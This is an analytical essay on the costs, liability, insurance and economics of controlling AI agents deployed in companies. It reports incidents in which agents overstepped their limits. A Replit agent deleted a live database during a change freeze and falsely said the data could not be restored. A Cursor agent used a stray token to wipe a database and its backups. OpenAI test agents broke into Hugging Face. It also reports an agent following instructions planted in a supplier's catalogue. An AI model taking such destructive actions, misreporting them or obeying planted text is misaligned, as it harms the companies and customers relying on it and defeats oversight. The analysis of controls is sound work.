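Help Net Security cites a 2025 IBM study in which organisations with a lot of "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without the company's approval, paid $670,000 more per breach on average. This evidence is more concrete than an opinion about maturity, but it covers all kinds of AI, not just agents. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI may also have weaker security in general. Even if shadow AI caused the whole difference, a company with a 5% chance of a breach each year would expect it to add $33,500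 a year.

In Anthropic's logs, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, which is much more encouraging than the survey results. However, this figure doesn't measure the share of companies with adequate controls, because a single restricted permission counted as a safeguard and agents that made more calls had more weight in the total.

A direct count of agents and their access would be better evidence, and a company can do this for itself. It can look for agents in its network records and, separately, in its bills from AI providers, then compare both lists with its registry. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many agents it has missed:

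estimated number of agents = (agents on first list × agents on second list) / agents on both lists

Suppose a company finds 60 agents in its network records and 50 in its bills, with 30 on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100 agents. The company has found 80 different agents, so it has probably missed about 20. If its registry correctly lists 55, around 45% of its agents are unregistered. The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to appear on the other. Heavily used agents probably appear on both, in which case the true total is higher than 100.

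## Who pays when an agent does damage?

When an agent does damage, the company that deployed it usually pays first. The company may recover little from its vendors or insurers, and its customers may recover little from the company. The best-documented cases are deleted databases and outages, which people outside the company notice quickly. Even in these cases, much of the evidence comes from founders' social media posts or press reports that the company disputes.

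### Deleted data

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose platform writes and runs software. The agent could change the live database directly, and it deleted the database even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports, based on his posts, that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since nothing in the platform blocked the deletion.

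The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back. He tried a rollback anyway and it worked, as the software blogger Vanlightly recounts. According to The Stack, Replit's own documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin's lasting loss was therefore mainly his time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund.

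PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms, had a more serious loss on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to the cloud provider Railway. The agent had run into a credential mismatch during a routine task. It found an API token stored elsewhere and used it to delete the data, according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*.

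The token had no limits on what it could do, and a single request could destroy both the data and the backups. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes a post in which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complained that there was no confirmation step and nothing to keep the agent away from live data.

The rental firms lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says the company recovered its data after two days, while the Indian Express describes a partial backup with significant gaps. Crane said the company had contacted lawyers. Most of the story comes from him, and he has an interest in blaming suppliers. PocketOS probably shares the responsibility, because it left a powerful token where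 the agent could find it.

The agent's written "confession" that it had guessed instead of checking, which news reports emphasized, is weak evidence of what went wrong. A language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data was gone. The permissions and the record of requests are more reliable evidence.

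Two later reports describe similar losses in less detail. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one. The developer had given it unrestricted rights, and the backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased months of editing, so the season could not air.

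### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. But Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, reports that Kiro had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

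Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. If so, the loss was small, and Amazon bore most of it in repair work.

The two accounts are compatible. An agent took a drastic step, and the access controls that should have stopped it were set up wrongly. Calling this user error may matter for Amazon's reputation, but it doesn't change how much the company loses. A company deciding whether to let an agent act alone should include the mistakes people make in setting its permissions when it estimates the expected harm.

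Other incidents at Amazon are harder to judge. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times of at least two outages, but Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon calling the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". After outages at Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, an internal document cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Fortune (2026) relays a CNBC report that someone deleted this reference from the document before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of these incidents involved AI tools and that AI did not cause it.

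AI laboratories have also misjudged their controls, despite having more money and expertise than most companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in, but OpenAI's own work was also delayed. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks afterwards, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

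### The company answers for its agent

An agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The best-known ruling on who is liable for an agent's mistakes concerns a chatbot. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha describe in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* how Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because another page on its website ruled out late applications.

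In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded a customer, Jake Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages. With interest and tribunal fees, the total was C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Many customers wouldn't go to a tribunal over that amount, so a company can be liable for a mistake and still pay only a few of the people it affected.

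Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. In the passage of the decision in Daly (2024), the tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Articles about the case often attribute that wording to the airline.

The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned a false statement rather than an action. Its reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to an agent that wrongly cancels a booking, since the company gave the agent the access to cancel it.

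California has ruled out a similar excuse by statute. Since January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm, argue that they couldn't have foreseen it, or blame somebody else for part of it.

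If a rental firm sued a company like PocketOS in California, the firm would still have to prove that the company had been careless or had broken its contract. The company couldn't argue in its defense that the agent had acted alone, but it could point out that the cloud provider had no confirmation step.

### What the vendor owes

A company can try to recover its losses from the agent's vendor, but the contract usually limits how much it can get. Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the past year and often exclude lost profits.

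Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for an agent, and the agent deletes a week's orders. The company loses $900,000 and its business customers lose $300,000. The vendor's contract caps its liability at one year's fees, and the company's contracts with its customers cap what it owes them at $100,000 in total.

| | Initial loss | Compensation received | Compensation paid | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
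| Company | $900,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $940,000 |
| Its customers | $300,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Vendor | $0 | $0 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The vendor bears 5% of the total loss, even if its product caused all of it. The customers bear $200,000, which gives the company less reason to pay for controls that would protect them.

Vendors have a reasonable case for caps. A vendor that could owe $1.2 million on a $60,000 contract would have to charge much more or turn away customers with valuable data. The company also knows better than the vendor what its data is worth, and it decides what the agent can access. This argument is weaker when the product gives the company no practical way to restrict access or require confirmation. Large buyers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap, but a company the size of PocketOS probably has little bargaining power.

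### People without a contract

People who have no contract with any of the companies involved can find it even harder to get compensation. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes an example from a discussion paper that a Singapore working group produced in May 2026. An agent has to sign its user up for a class at midnight but can't get her data because a server is down for maintenance. It breaks into the server and leaks other people's personal information.

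To win a negligence claim, those people would have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused their loss. The companies that built the model and its tools, the cloud host, and the company or person using the agent each controlled only part of what happened. A court normally requires only that the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happened, but even that is hard to show when nobody expected a booking agent to attack a server.

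The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will help some victims. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including cloud software. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence that it is required to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. The maker can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

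However, the directive covers few of the losses that business agents are likely to cause. Under the text from the Council of the European Union, only individuals can claim, not companies. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for property used only for work or data used professionally. If an agent deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim, but a company like PocketOS would have none for its database. A traveller who arrived to find no rental car probably wouldn't have a claim either, because a lost booking isn't one of the listed kinds of damage.

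The directive can also apply to companies that don't sell software. A company counts as the manufacturer if it develops an agent for its own use or substantially modifies somebody else's agent before putting it into service. An insurer that built its own claims agent could therefore be liable for the kinds of damage the directive covers.

Many countries have been slow to turn the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had done so. Ireland had not even published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Claimants generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until national law implements it, so the delay could leave some of them under the old rules. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed similar treatment for software, but its final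 report isn't due until late 2027.

For other losses, claimants in the EU depend mostly on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in those rules but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

The EU has postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, which may also make some claims harder to prove. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage suffered. The high-risk duties could provide such rules, but the main ones don't apply yet. The delay will make little difference to claims over invoice or booking agents, which would rarely count as high-risk.

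### Gaps in ordinary insurance

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI, so a company could claim for an AI's mistake as it would for any other. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* calls this "silent AI" coverage and describes how insurers are ending it. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies cover claims by other people for injury, property damage, defamation and similar harm. One exclusion removes all of this cover where generative AI caused the harm, while another removes only the cover for defamation and advertising.

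AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from standard liability policies, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Taken literally, that could exclude a claim about a delivery accident because an agent had planned the route. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions, so the requests show what insurers may do, but not how many companies have already lost cover.

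The trade press nevertheless reports that exclusions are spreading. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) was telling brokers that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most of their clients hadn't checked. Erin Kenneally gives a similar warning in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Her company sells evidence that helps insurers price AI risks, so she benefits if they take the problem seriously.

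Cyber insurance has moved in the other direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover security failures caused by AI. But these policies are typically written for cases where an intruder got in. At PocketOS, the company's own agent used a valid token, so there was no intruder and a standard cyber policy might not have paid. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes how agents are complicating insurers' definitions of a hack.

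Cyber policies that cover AI may pay much less for an AI claim than their headline limit. In Infosecurity Magazine's example, a company with $5 million of cover might receive only $500,000. With that payout, the company that lost $940,000 in the earlier example would have to pay $440,000 itself, even if the insurer accepted the claim in full.

### Policies written for AI

A few insurers and brokers now offer cover specifically for AI mistakes. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) describes a commercial property firm that tried to insure its agent as an ordinary employee but had to take out a special policy. The broker Founder Shield adds AI malfunctions to professional policies, which cover losses a company causes its clients. For an extra charge, the cover can include problems such as an AI ordering far too much stock. Munich Re insures both companies that build AI models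 and companies that use them.

Before offering cover, the specialist insurer Armilla tests a company's models and checks how the company manages risk. It declines anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. Armilla's tests, like a company's own logs, measure common errors better than rare, expensive ones.

The market for AI insurance is still small. Deloitte expects annual premiums to reach as much as $4.8 billion worldwide by 2032. Michael von Gablenz, who runs Munich Re's AI insurance business, thinks the market could eventually be larger than the cyber insurance market, though his business would benefit from that growth.

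### Why insurers struggle to set a price

Insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and agents haven't been in use long enough to provide many. Suppose an insurer has followed 300 similar companies for a year and none has had a major loss. If each company had a 1% chance of one, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the insurer can't confidently rule out a 1% risk. For a loss of $5 million, the expected cost per company could be between almost nothing and $50,000 a year. The records also go out of date whenever companies switch to new models or give their agents more authority.

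Insurers also worry about one fault hitting many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It would pay an average of $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, there is less than a 0.2% chance of more than 20 losses in one year, so $20 million would almost always cover the year's claims. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and the only danger is a fault that affects them all, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century.

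According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims from the same AI failure. Some insurers therefore exclude failures that hit many customers at once, which leaves those customers uninsured against what could be the most expensive kind of failure.

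In the worst case, the agents share a model and can also act without approval. If a faulty update made agents misread invoices, companies whose agents only draft payments could catch many of the mistakes, while those whose agents send payments without approval would lose money immediately. An insurer that knows which model its customers use, but not what each agent can do without approval, may therefore misjudge how much it could lose.

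### Losses nobody hears about

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data-security software, including a product for agents. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many cases the count misses. The total would be about 1,900 if one in ten such incidents became known, and nearly 19,000 if one in 100 did. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many agents were running.

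Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about losses caused by agents, because disclosure may drive customers away and give evidence to anyone planning to sue. The losses at Replit and PocketOS became public because Lemkin and Crane posted about them, and Amazon's outage became public because employees spoke to reporters. A finance department that finds 200 wrong refunds will probably correct them and tell nobody outside the company. Small errors like these could cost businesses more in total than deleted databases do, but there is no good estimate of either.

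The known cases don't give a reliable average loss either. Dramatic failures are more likely to make the news, which raises the average, but the most expensive ones may end in confidential settlements, which would lower it. Estimates of losses from AI can also include losses that have little to do with companies' own agents. For example, Infosecurity Magazine cites $893 million in AI-enabled fraud that the FBI recorded in one year, but people lost that money to criminals using AI.

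Insurers may eventually have the best data, because a company has to describe its loss to make a claim. But they won't see losses that their policies exclude or that are too small to claim for. A company can also record every action by its own agents that somebody had to reverse, what it cost to fix, and every harmful action that a control blocked. These records would be more useful for estimating its expected losses than a list of other companies' disasters.

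## Why do controls arrive after deployment?

Companies often give AI agents access to their systems before adding controls. In Avanade's survey, 25% of respondents whose companies had deployed or expanded AI quickly reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions, according to Help Net Security. The delay may be a mistake or a way of passing costs on to other people, but a company can also have good reason to learn how its agents behave before deciding how to control them.

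### Harm that falls on other people

A company has less reason to pay for controls if somebody else bears part of the harm those controls prevent. The cost model of approval shows how much this can change the company's choice. Suppose again that a review costs $2, the expected harm per unreviewed action is $1.60, and *b*, how strongly errors spread, is 1.5.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Autonomy it chooses | Its own cost per action | Cost to others | Total cost |
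|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | $1.98 | $0 | $1.98 |
| 75% | 22% | $1.91 | $0.12 | $2.03 |
| 50% | 50% | $1.70 | $0.70 | $2.40 |
| 25% | 100% | $1.00 | $3.00 | $4.00 |

A company that bears half the harm from its agent's actions leaves half of them unreviewed, compared with 8% if it bore all the harm. Reviewing less saves the company about 21 cents per action but adds about 63 cents to the harm other people bear. If the company bears less than about 31% of the harm, it does best to stop reviewing.

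A company that bears all of the harm but underestimates it by half also chooses 50% autonomy. It expects to pay $1.70 per action but pays $2.40. The losses will eventually appear in its accounts, so it can correct the mistake. A company that passes half the harm on to others has no mistake to correct, because $1.70 is its lowest cost.

*The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review article by Anderson and Moore, argues that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer from the failure. In their example of card fraud, American banks generally had to refund a disputed transaction unless they could show that the customer was trying to cheat. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore think their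 staff became careless because they knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

The two countries' banks differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that liability caused the difference. But it suggests that companies may take less care when they can pass harm on to others, even if they don't spend less on security. A large security budget is therefore weak evidence that a company controls its agents well.

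Agents can also harm people who have no dealings with the company. When the procurement agent described by Darapaneni and colleagues followed instructions planted in a supplier's catalogue, a rival supplier lost the chance to compete for forty orders. The planted text, the model, the agent's authority and the monthly review all contributed, so the rival would need the company's records to show who was responsible, which is harder when the logs are poor.

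The same conflict can arise between a company and its staff. A mid-level manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Avanade's researchers about uploading business information to a personal AI app while understanding the security implications. The manager benefits from the app, but the company would bear most of the harm from a leak.

Fines can give companies a reason to prevent harm to others, but only if someone is likely to detect the failure. In an illustrative case from Darapaneni and colleagues, safeguards cost 100 million rupees a year, while a breach could bring a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and 1 billion in reputational damage. The safeguards are worth paying for if the annual chance of a breach that leads to a penalty is above about 2.9%, so a company that expects to escape detection may go without them.

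Harm to others can't be the whole explanation, because companies also lack controls against losses they would bear themselves. PocketOS left a token where its agent could use it to destroy the company's own database and backups. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing how companies control agents that handle their own money with how they control agents that handle customers' data. If they control the agents that handle their own money much better, harm to others is probably an important cause.

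### The price of waiting

Inflated returns make delaying deployment look expensive. In the earlier example of 100 employees with agents, the reported gain after licences was $1,272,000 a year, and the corrected gain was $68,000. Managers who believe the reported figure would expect a three-month security review before deployment to cost $318,000 in lost gains, but the corrected figure puts the loss at $17,000.

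Suppose doing the review first would prevent $60,000 of expected losses, and the review costs the same whenever the company does it. A manager who believes the reported gain will deploy first. On the corrected figure, the company would be $43,000 better off waiting. But if employees really save four hours a week, the gain after all costs is $804,000 a year. Waiting three months would then forgo $201,000, so deploying first would be better.

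These figures are for agents that do nothing during the review. In the meantime, a company can usually let them draft work for employees to check. If drafting provides half the gain, the company loses half as much by waiting.

Managers feel pressure to move faster. In Avanade's survey, 87% said that AI initiatives need faster authorization to stay competitive, and 91% of this group said their company needs to approve, monitor and control AI more effectively. About 79% of all respondents therefore wanted both. The two wishes can be compatible, since poor organisation rather than thoroughness may be what slows an approval process.

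Other answers in the survey make impatience look less important. Strong governance, access controls and responsible use were among the highest priorities for 45% of respondents, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible. But respondents who call controls a priority may still be unwilling to delay a project for them.

A manager who expects a huge return should also find it easier to pay for controls. Inflated expectations of returns therefore better explain why companies deploy agents before controls are ready than why controls are still missing a year later. To measure the effect of these expectations, researchers would need to know what return each company expected and when its controls started working.

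### Regular gains and rare losses

Managers can see an agent's gains every month, for example in a shorter queue of customer requests, while the benefit of a control is a loss that doesn't happen. Willemson points out in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that companies can measure the return on an ordinary investment from the income it produces, but have no such measure for a loss that never occurs.

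Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of making an error that costs $2 million. A control that costs $15,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.5%, which would reduce the expected loss by $30,000 a year, so the control is a good investment. But a manager who skips it and stays in the job for three years has a 94% chance of seeing no such error, and will have saved $45,000. A company that promotes managers on their results will usually reward them for skipping the control.

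Missing controls can also go unnoticed for a long time. Darapaneni and colleagues consider an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls each year and finds 80% of the faults in the controls inspected. The chance of finding any particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. Nearly a third of faults would therefore remain undetected after three years, and by then the manager responsible may have moved to another job.

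A well-publicised loss at one company can make the danger obvious to others. Lawrence Gordon, who studies the economics of cybersecurity at the University of Maryland, told Smith Brain Trust (2022), a publication of its business school, that the trouble at the retailer Target changed what all other companies had to do about chips in payment cards. He also said that companies have to follow when a competitor improves its security. If the same happens with agents, companies will add many controls soon after the first widely publicised disaster.

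However, some losses from agents appear quickly and are easy to trace. An unexpectedly large token bill arrives within weeks, yet some companies in VentureBeat's survey couldn't stop runaway spending. In Avanade's survey, 46% of respondents whose companies had deployed or expanded AI quickly reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems. Not every problem causes a loss, and slower companies may have reported just as many, but problems noticed by nearly half of these respondents are not rare. The rarity of losses therefore probably explains why companies lack protection against disasters, such as a deleted database, better than it explains why everyday controls fail.

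### Two budgets

The department that uses an agent may not pay for its controls. Suppose an agent saves the support department $200,000 a year. Without controls, it causes expected losses of $150,000, which the company pays from a central account. Controls would cost the security department $60,000 and reduce these losses to $50,000.

| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Support department | +$200,000 | +$200,000 |
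| Security department | $0 | −$60,000 |
| Central account | −$150,000 | −$50,000 |
| Company as a whole | +$50,000 | +$90,000 |

The company gains $40,000 from the controls, but the support department gains nothing and the security department has to pay for them. Annual budgets can add a delay even when everyone agrees that the controls are worthwhile. If the support department buys the agent in March and the security department gets no new money until January, the controls arrive at least ten months late.

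The company can remove the conflict by charging the support department for both the controls and the losses. The department then gains $90,000 with controls and $50,000 without them, so it has good reason to ask for controls before deployment.

There is little direct evidence that split budgets delay controls on agents. In Avanade's survey, 37% of respondents said AI had created confusion about who owns a decision, but they could have meant responsibility for the AI's output rather than budgets. Lack of money doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Respondents named security, privacy, governance and compliance most often as an area of heavy AI investment (47%), though 94% said their governance and risk management needed further development.

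Among companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion, 90% of respondents said they needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI, compared with 70% at larger companies. If split budgets were the main reason controls arrive late, the largest companies should have worse controls, because they probably have the most separate budgets. But they also have more security staff, which may hide the effect of split budgets.

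### Slow hiring and slow tools

A company can connect an agent to its systems in an afternoon, but it may need months to find and train people who can judge the agent's work. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day and five reviewers check 100 each, or half the total. If the agents are taking 10,000 actions a day within three months, the same reviewers check only 5%. Hiring five more would raise that to 10%, and the company would need 50 reviewers to check half again.

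Catalini and colleagues expect checking to fall behind because it depends on human time. They also point out that the first AI systems to spread widely produced chat, images and short pieces of code. People can check these in seconds. Companies that got used to these systems may not have realised how many reviewers they would need for agents doing longer and riskier tasks.

Vendors have reasons to supply security tools late. Anderson and Moore consider the attitude "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many software markets, because customers reward new features and early release. A vendor that wants its product to become a platform also has to attract other companies to build for it, and strict security makes their work harder.

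Buyers can't easily tell a secure product from an insecure one, so they have little reason to pay more for security. Anderson and Moore explain this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Half the cars are good and worth $2,000, half are bad and worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers might offer the average of $1,500, but nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls towards $1,000. Similarly, a vendor that spends more on securing its agents will struggle to charge more for them unless buyers can verify the result.

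Some controls are useful only after many companies adopt them. A standard way for a shop to recognise a customer's agent does nothing until both shops and agent developers use it. Anderson and Moore write that SSH and IPsec, two methods of securing connections between computers, overcame this problem because each company could benefit from using them internally before others adopted them. Least privilege and logs also benefit a company that introduces them alone.

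A shortage of reviewers also doesn't force a company to expand its agents' work. The company in the example could have held its agents at 1,000 actions a day until it had hired more people. Slow hiring and slow tools are a convincing reason for weak review and monitoring, but they are a poor excuse for lacking basic limits. Many missing controls don't need scarce experts or new tools, since companies can already set daily spending limits, issue temporary keys and store backups where agents can't reach them.

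### How much to spend on controls

Some missing controls may not be worth their price. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a model for deciding how much to spend on information security. Active Cyber (2026), a cybersecurity blog, still describes it as a widely applied benchmark.

In the model, *L* is the potential loss multiplied by the chance that someone attempts an attack, and *v* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The expected loss without further security is therefore *vL*. Spending an amount *z* on security reduces the chance of success from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the company chooses *z* to maximise its net benefit:

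net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar of spending prevents less loss than the one before. The company should keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. In one version of the model, spending *z* dollars reduces the expected loss from *vL* to *vL*/(1 + *αz*), where *α* measures how effective the spending is. The table uses a *vL* of $400,000 and an *α* of 1/100,000.

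| Spending on controls | Remaining expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | $266,667 | $316,667 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | $133,333 | $333,333 |
| $400,000 | $80,000 | $480,000 |

The company does best by spending $100,000, or 25% of the initial expected loss, and accepting the remaining risk. Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad families of formulas, the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Darapaneni and colleagues apply this result to agents and conclude that reviewers, automatic stops, record-keeping and other controls together should cost no more than a third of the harm expected from the agents' actions.

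This cap assumes that the company already has basic security in place, so that additional protection has no fixed cost. Companies with new agents often don't, and may have to build a registry, new logs and a system for checking tool calls before they get any protection. If this costs $60,000 in the example, the best amount to spend rises to $160,000, or 40% of the expected loss. Spending and the remaining expected loss then total $360,000, which is still less than the $400,000 cost of doing nothing.

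The model also includes only the company's own losses. If other people bear half of the $400,000, the company minimizes its own costs by spending about $41,000 instead of $100,000, and the combined cost to everyone rises from $300,000 to about $324,000. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company cares only about average losses, and they exclude catastrophic ones, so a company that an agent's mistake could bankrupt should spend more.

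Another assumption is that the company can't change how often threats occur. This is reasonable for outside attackers, but a company decides what its own agents may do. In one of the two families of formulas, spending is worthwhile only for moderately vulnerable information, because protecting extremely vulnerable information costs too much for the small reduction in risk. A company that applied this result carelessly to agents could leave the most dangerous ones uncontrolled. If it can't make an agent safe at a reasonable price, it should withhold access from it instead.

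Later researchers found that the 37% cap doesn't hold in general. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who changed the original assumptions considerably. Willemson kept the original assumptions and found cases where the best level of spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition on how smoothly the risk declines, he found cases where it is close to 100%.

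His examples start from controls that can remove a threat completely for a finite price. If the expected loss is $400,000 and each dollar spent removes slightly more than a dollar of it, the company should keep spending until it has eliminated the risk. Some controls on agents may work roughly like this. If a company gradually replaces broad permissions with narrow ones, for example, the last replacement may prevent as much harm as the first.

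Nobody knows which formula best describes real companies, so the 37% figure is a poor budget rule for agents. A Japanese study of email viruses favoured one of the two original families of formulas over the other, but the later Willemson paper describes this as only remote evidence because the study tested no alternatives. The 37% figure also can't justify adding controls late, because all decisions and outcomes in the model happen at the same moment.

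### Learning where controls are needed

A better argument for delay is that companies don't know where their agents will fail. Suppose an agent has four possible weaknesses, each with a control that costs $50,000, and only one will cause trouble. Buying all four controls in advance costs $200,000. A company that waits for the first failure and then buys the right control pays $50,000 plus the cost of that failure. Waiting is cheaper if the failure costs less than $150,000.

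Böhme and Moore (2010) study a more realistic version of this problem. In their model, a company faces 25 possible attacks and can buy a defence against each. The attacker always chooses the cheapest attack that still works, but the company is unsure which one that is. The company either chooses all its defences at the start or adds more after seeing what the attacker does. The asset is worth $1 million, and the company loses $25,000 in each successful attack.

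| Uncertainty about attacks | When the company can buy defences | Defences at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate | Only at the start | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| Moderate | At any time | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High | Only at the start | 0 | 100% | None |
| High | At any time | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high | At any time | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

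When uncertainty is moderate, a company that can add defences later suffers more attacks but gets a much better return, because it spends less on defences it doesn't need. When uncertainty is high, a company that has to decide everything in advance gives up on security altogether. Böhme and Moore conclude that some successful attacks can be a side effect of a sensible strategy.

Early controls can also fit badly because behaviour changes in response to them. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and purchases made without the card. The banks had expected losses from stolen cards to fall, but had not expected fraud to shift so quickly. If a company restricts an agent, the agent may likewise use another tool to reach the same goal.

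These results support only a limited delay in adding controls. Even with very high uncertainty, the company in the model starts with three defences. Each attack costs it only 2.5% of the asset's value, so it survives to learn from the attack. To learn, the company must also notice the attack and find its cause, so an agent needs logs from the first day. Böhme and Moore leave out harm to other people and warn that the best strategy for the company may still require public intervention.

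Learning how an agent behaves costs a company least when the agent's mistakes can do little harm. For example, an invoice agent could draft payments for two months while clerks correct and enter them. The company could use the logs to see which records and tools the agent needs, and the clerks' corrections to see where it makes mistakes. It could then write narrower permissions and set sensible limits before letting the agent pay anyone.

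### The early years of cloud computing

Cloud computing is a useful precedent because companies adopted it before many of its present controls existed. Amazon began renting out storage and servers over the internet in 2006. It introduced a detailed system of identities and permissions in 2010 and a general log of account activity in 2013. After many customers had exposed private files by mistake, it added a setting in 2018 that let them block public access to all the storage in an account.

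Employees could rent a cloud server with a credit card, often without telling the IT department, much as they now sign up for AI tools. Many companies started with test systems and public websites and moved sensitive records later. This gave them and their providers time to learn which mistakes people made. A complete set of rules written in 2006 would probably have missed some of these mistakes and slowed harmless uses.

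Some customers suffered heavy losses because of weak controls. In 2014 an intruder got into the cloud account of Code Spaces, which stored other companies' software code, and deleted most of its data and backups. Code Spaces shut down. Keeping a separate backup was already standard advice, yet PocketOS also lacked one in 2026.

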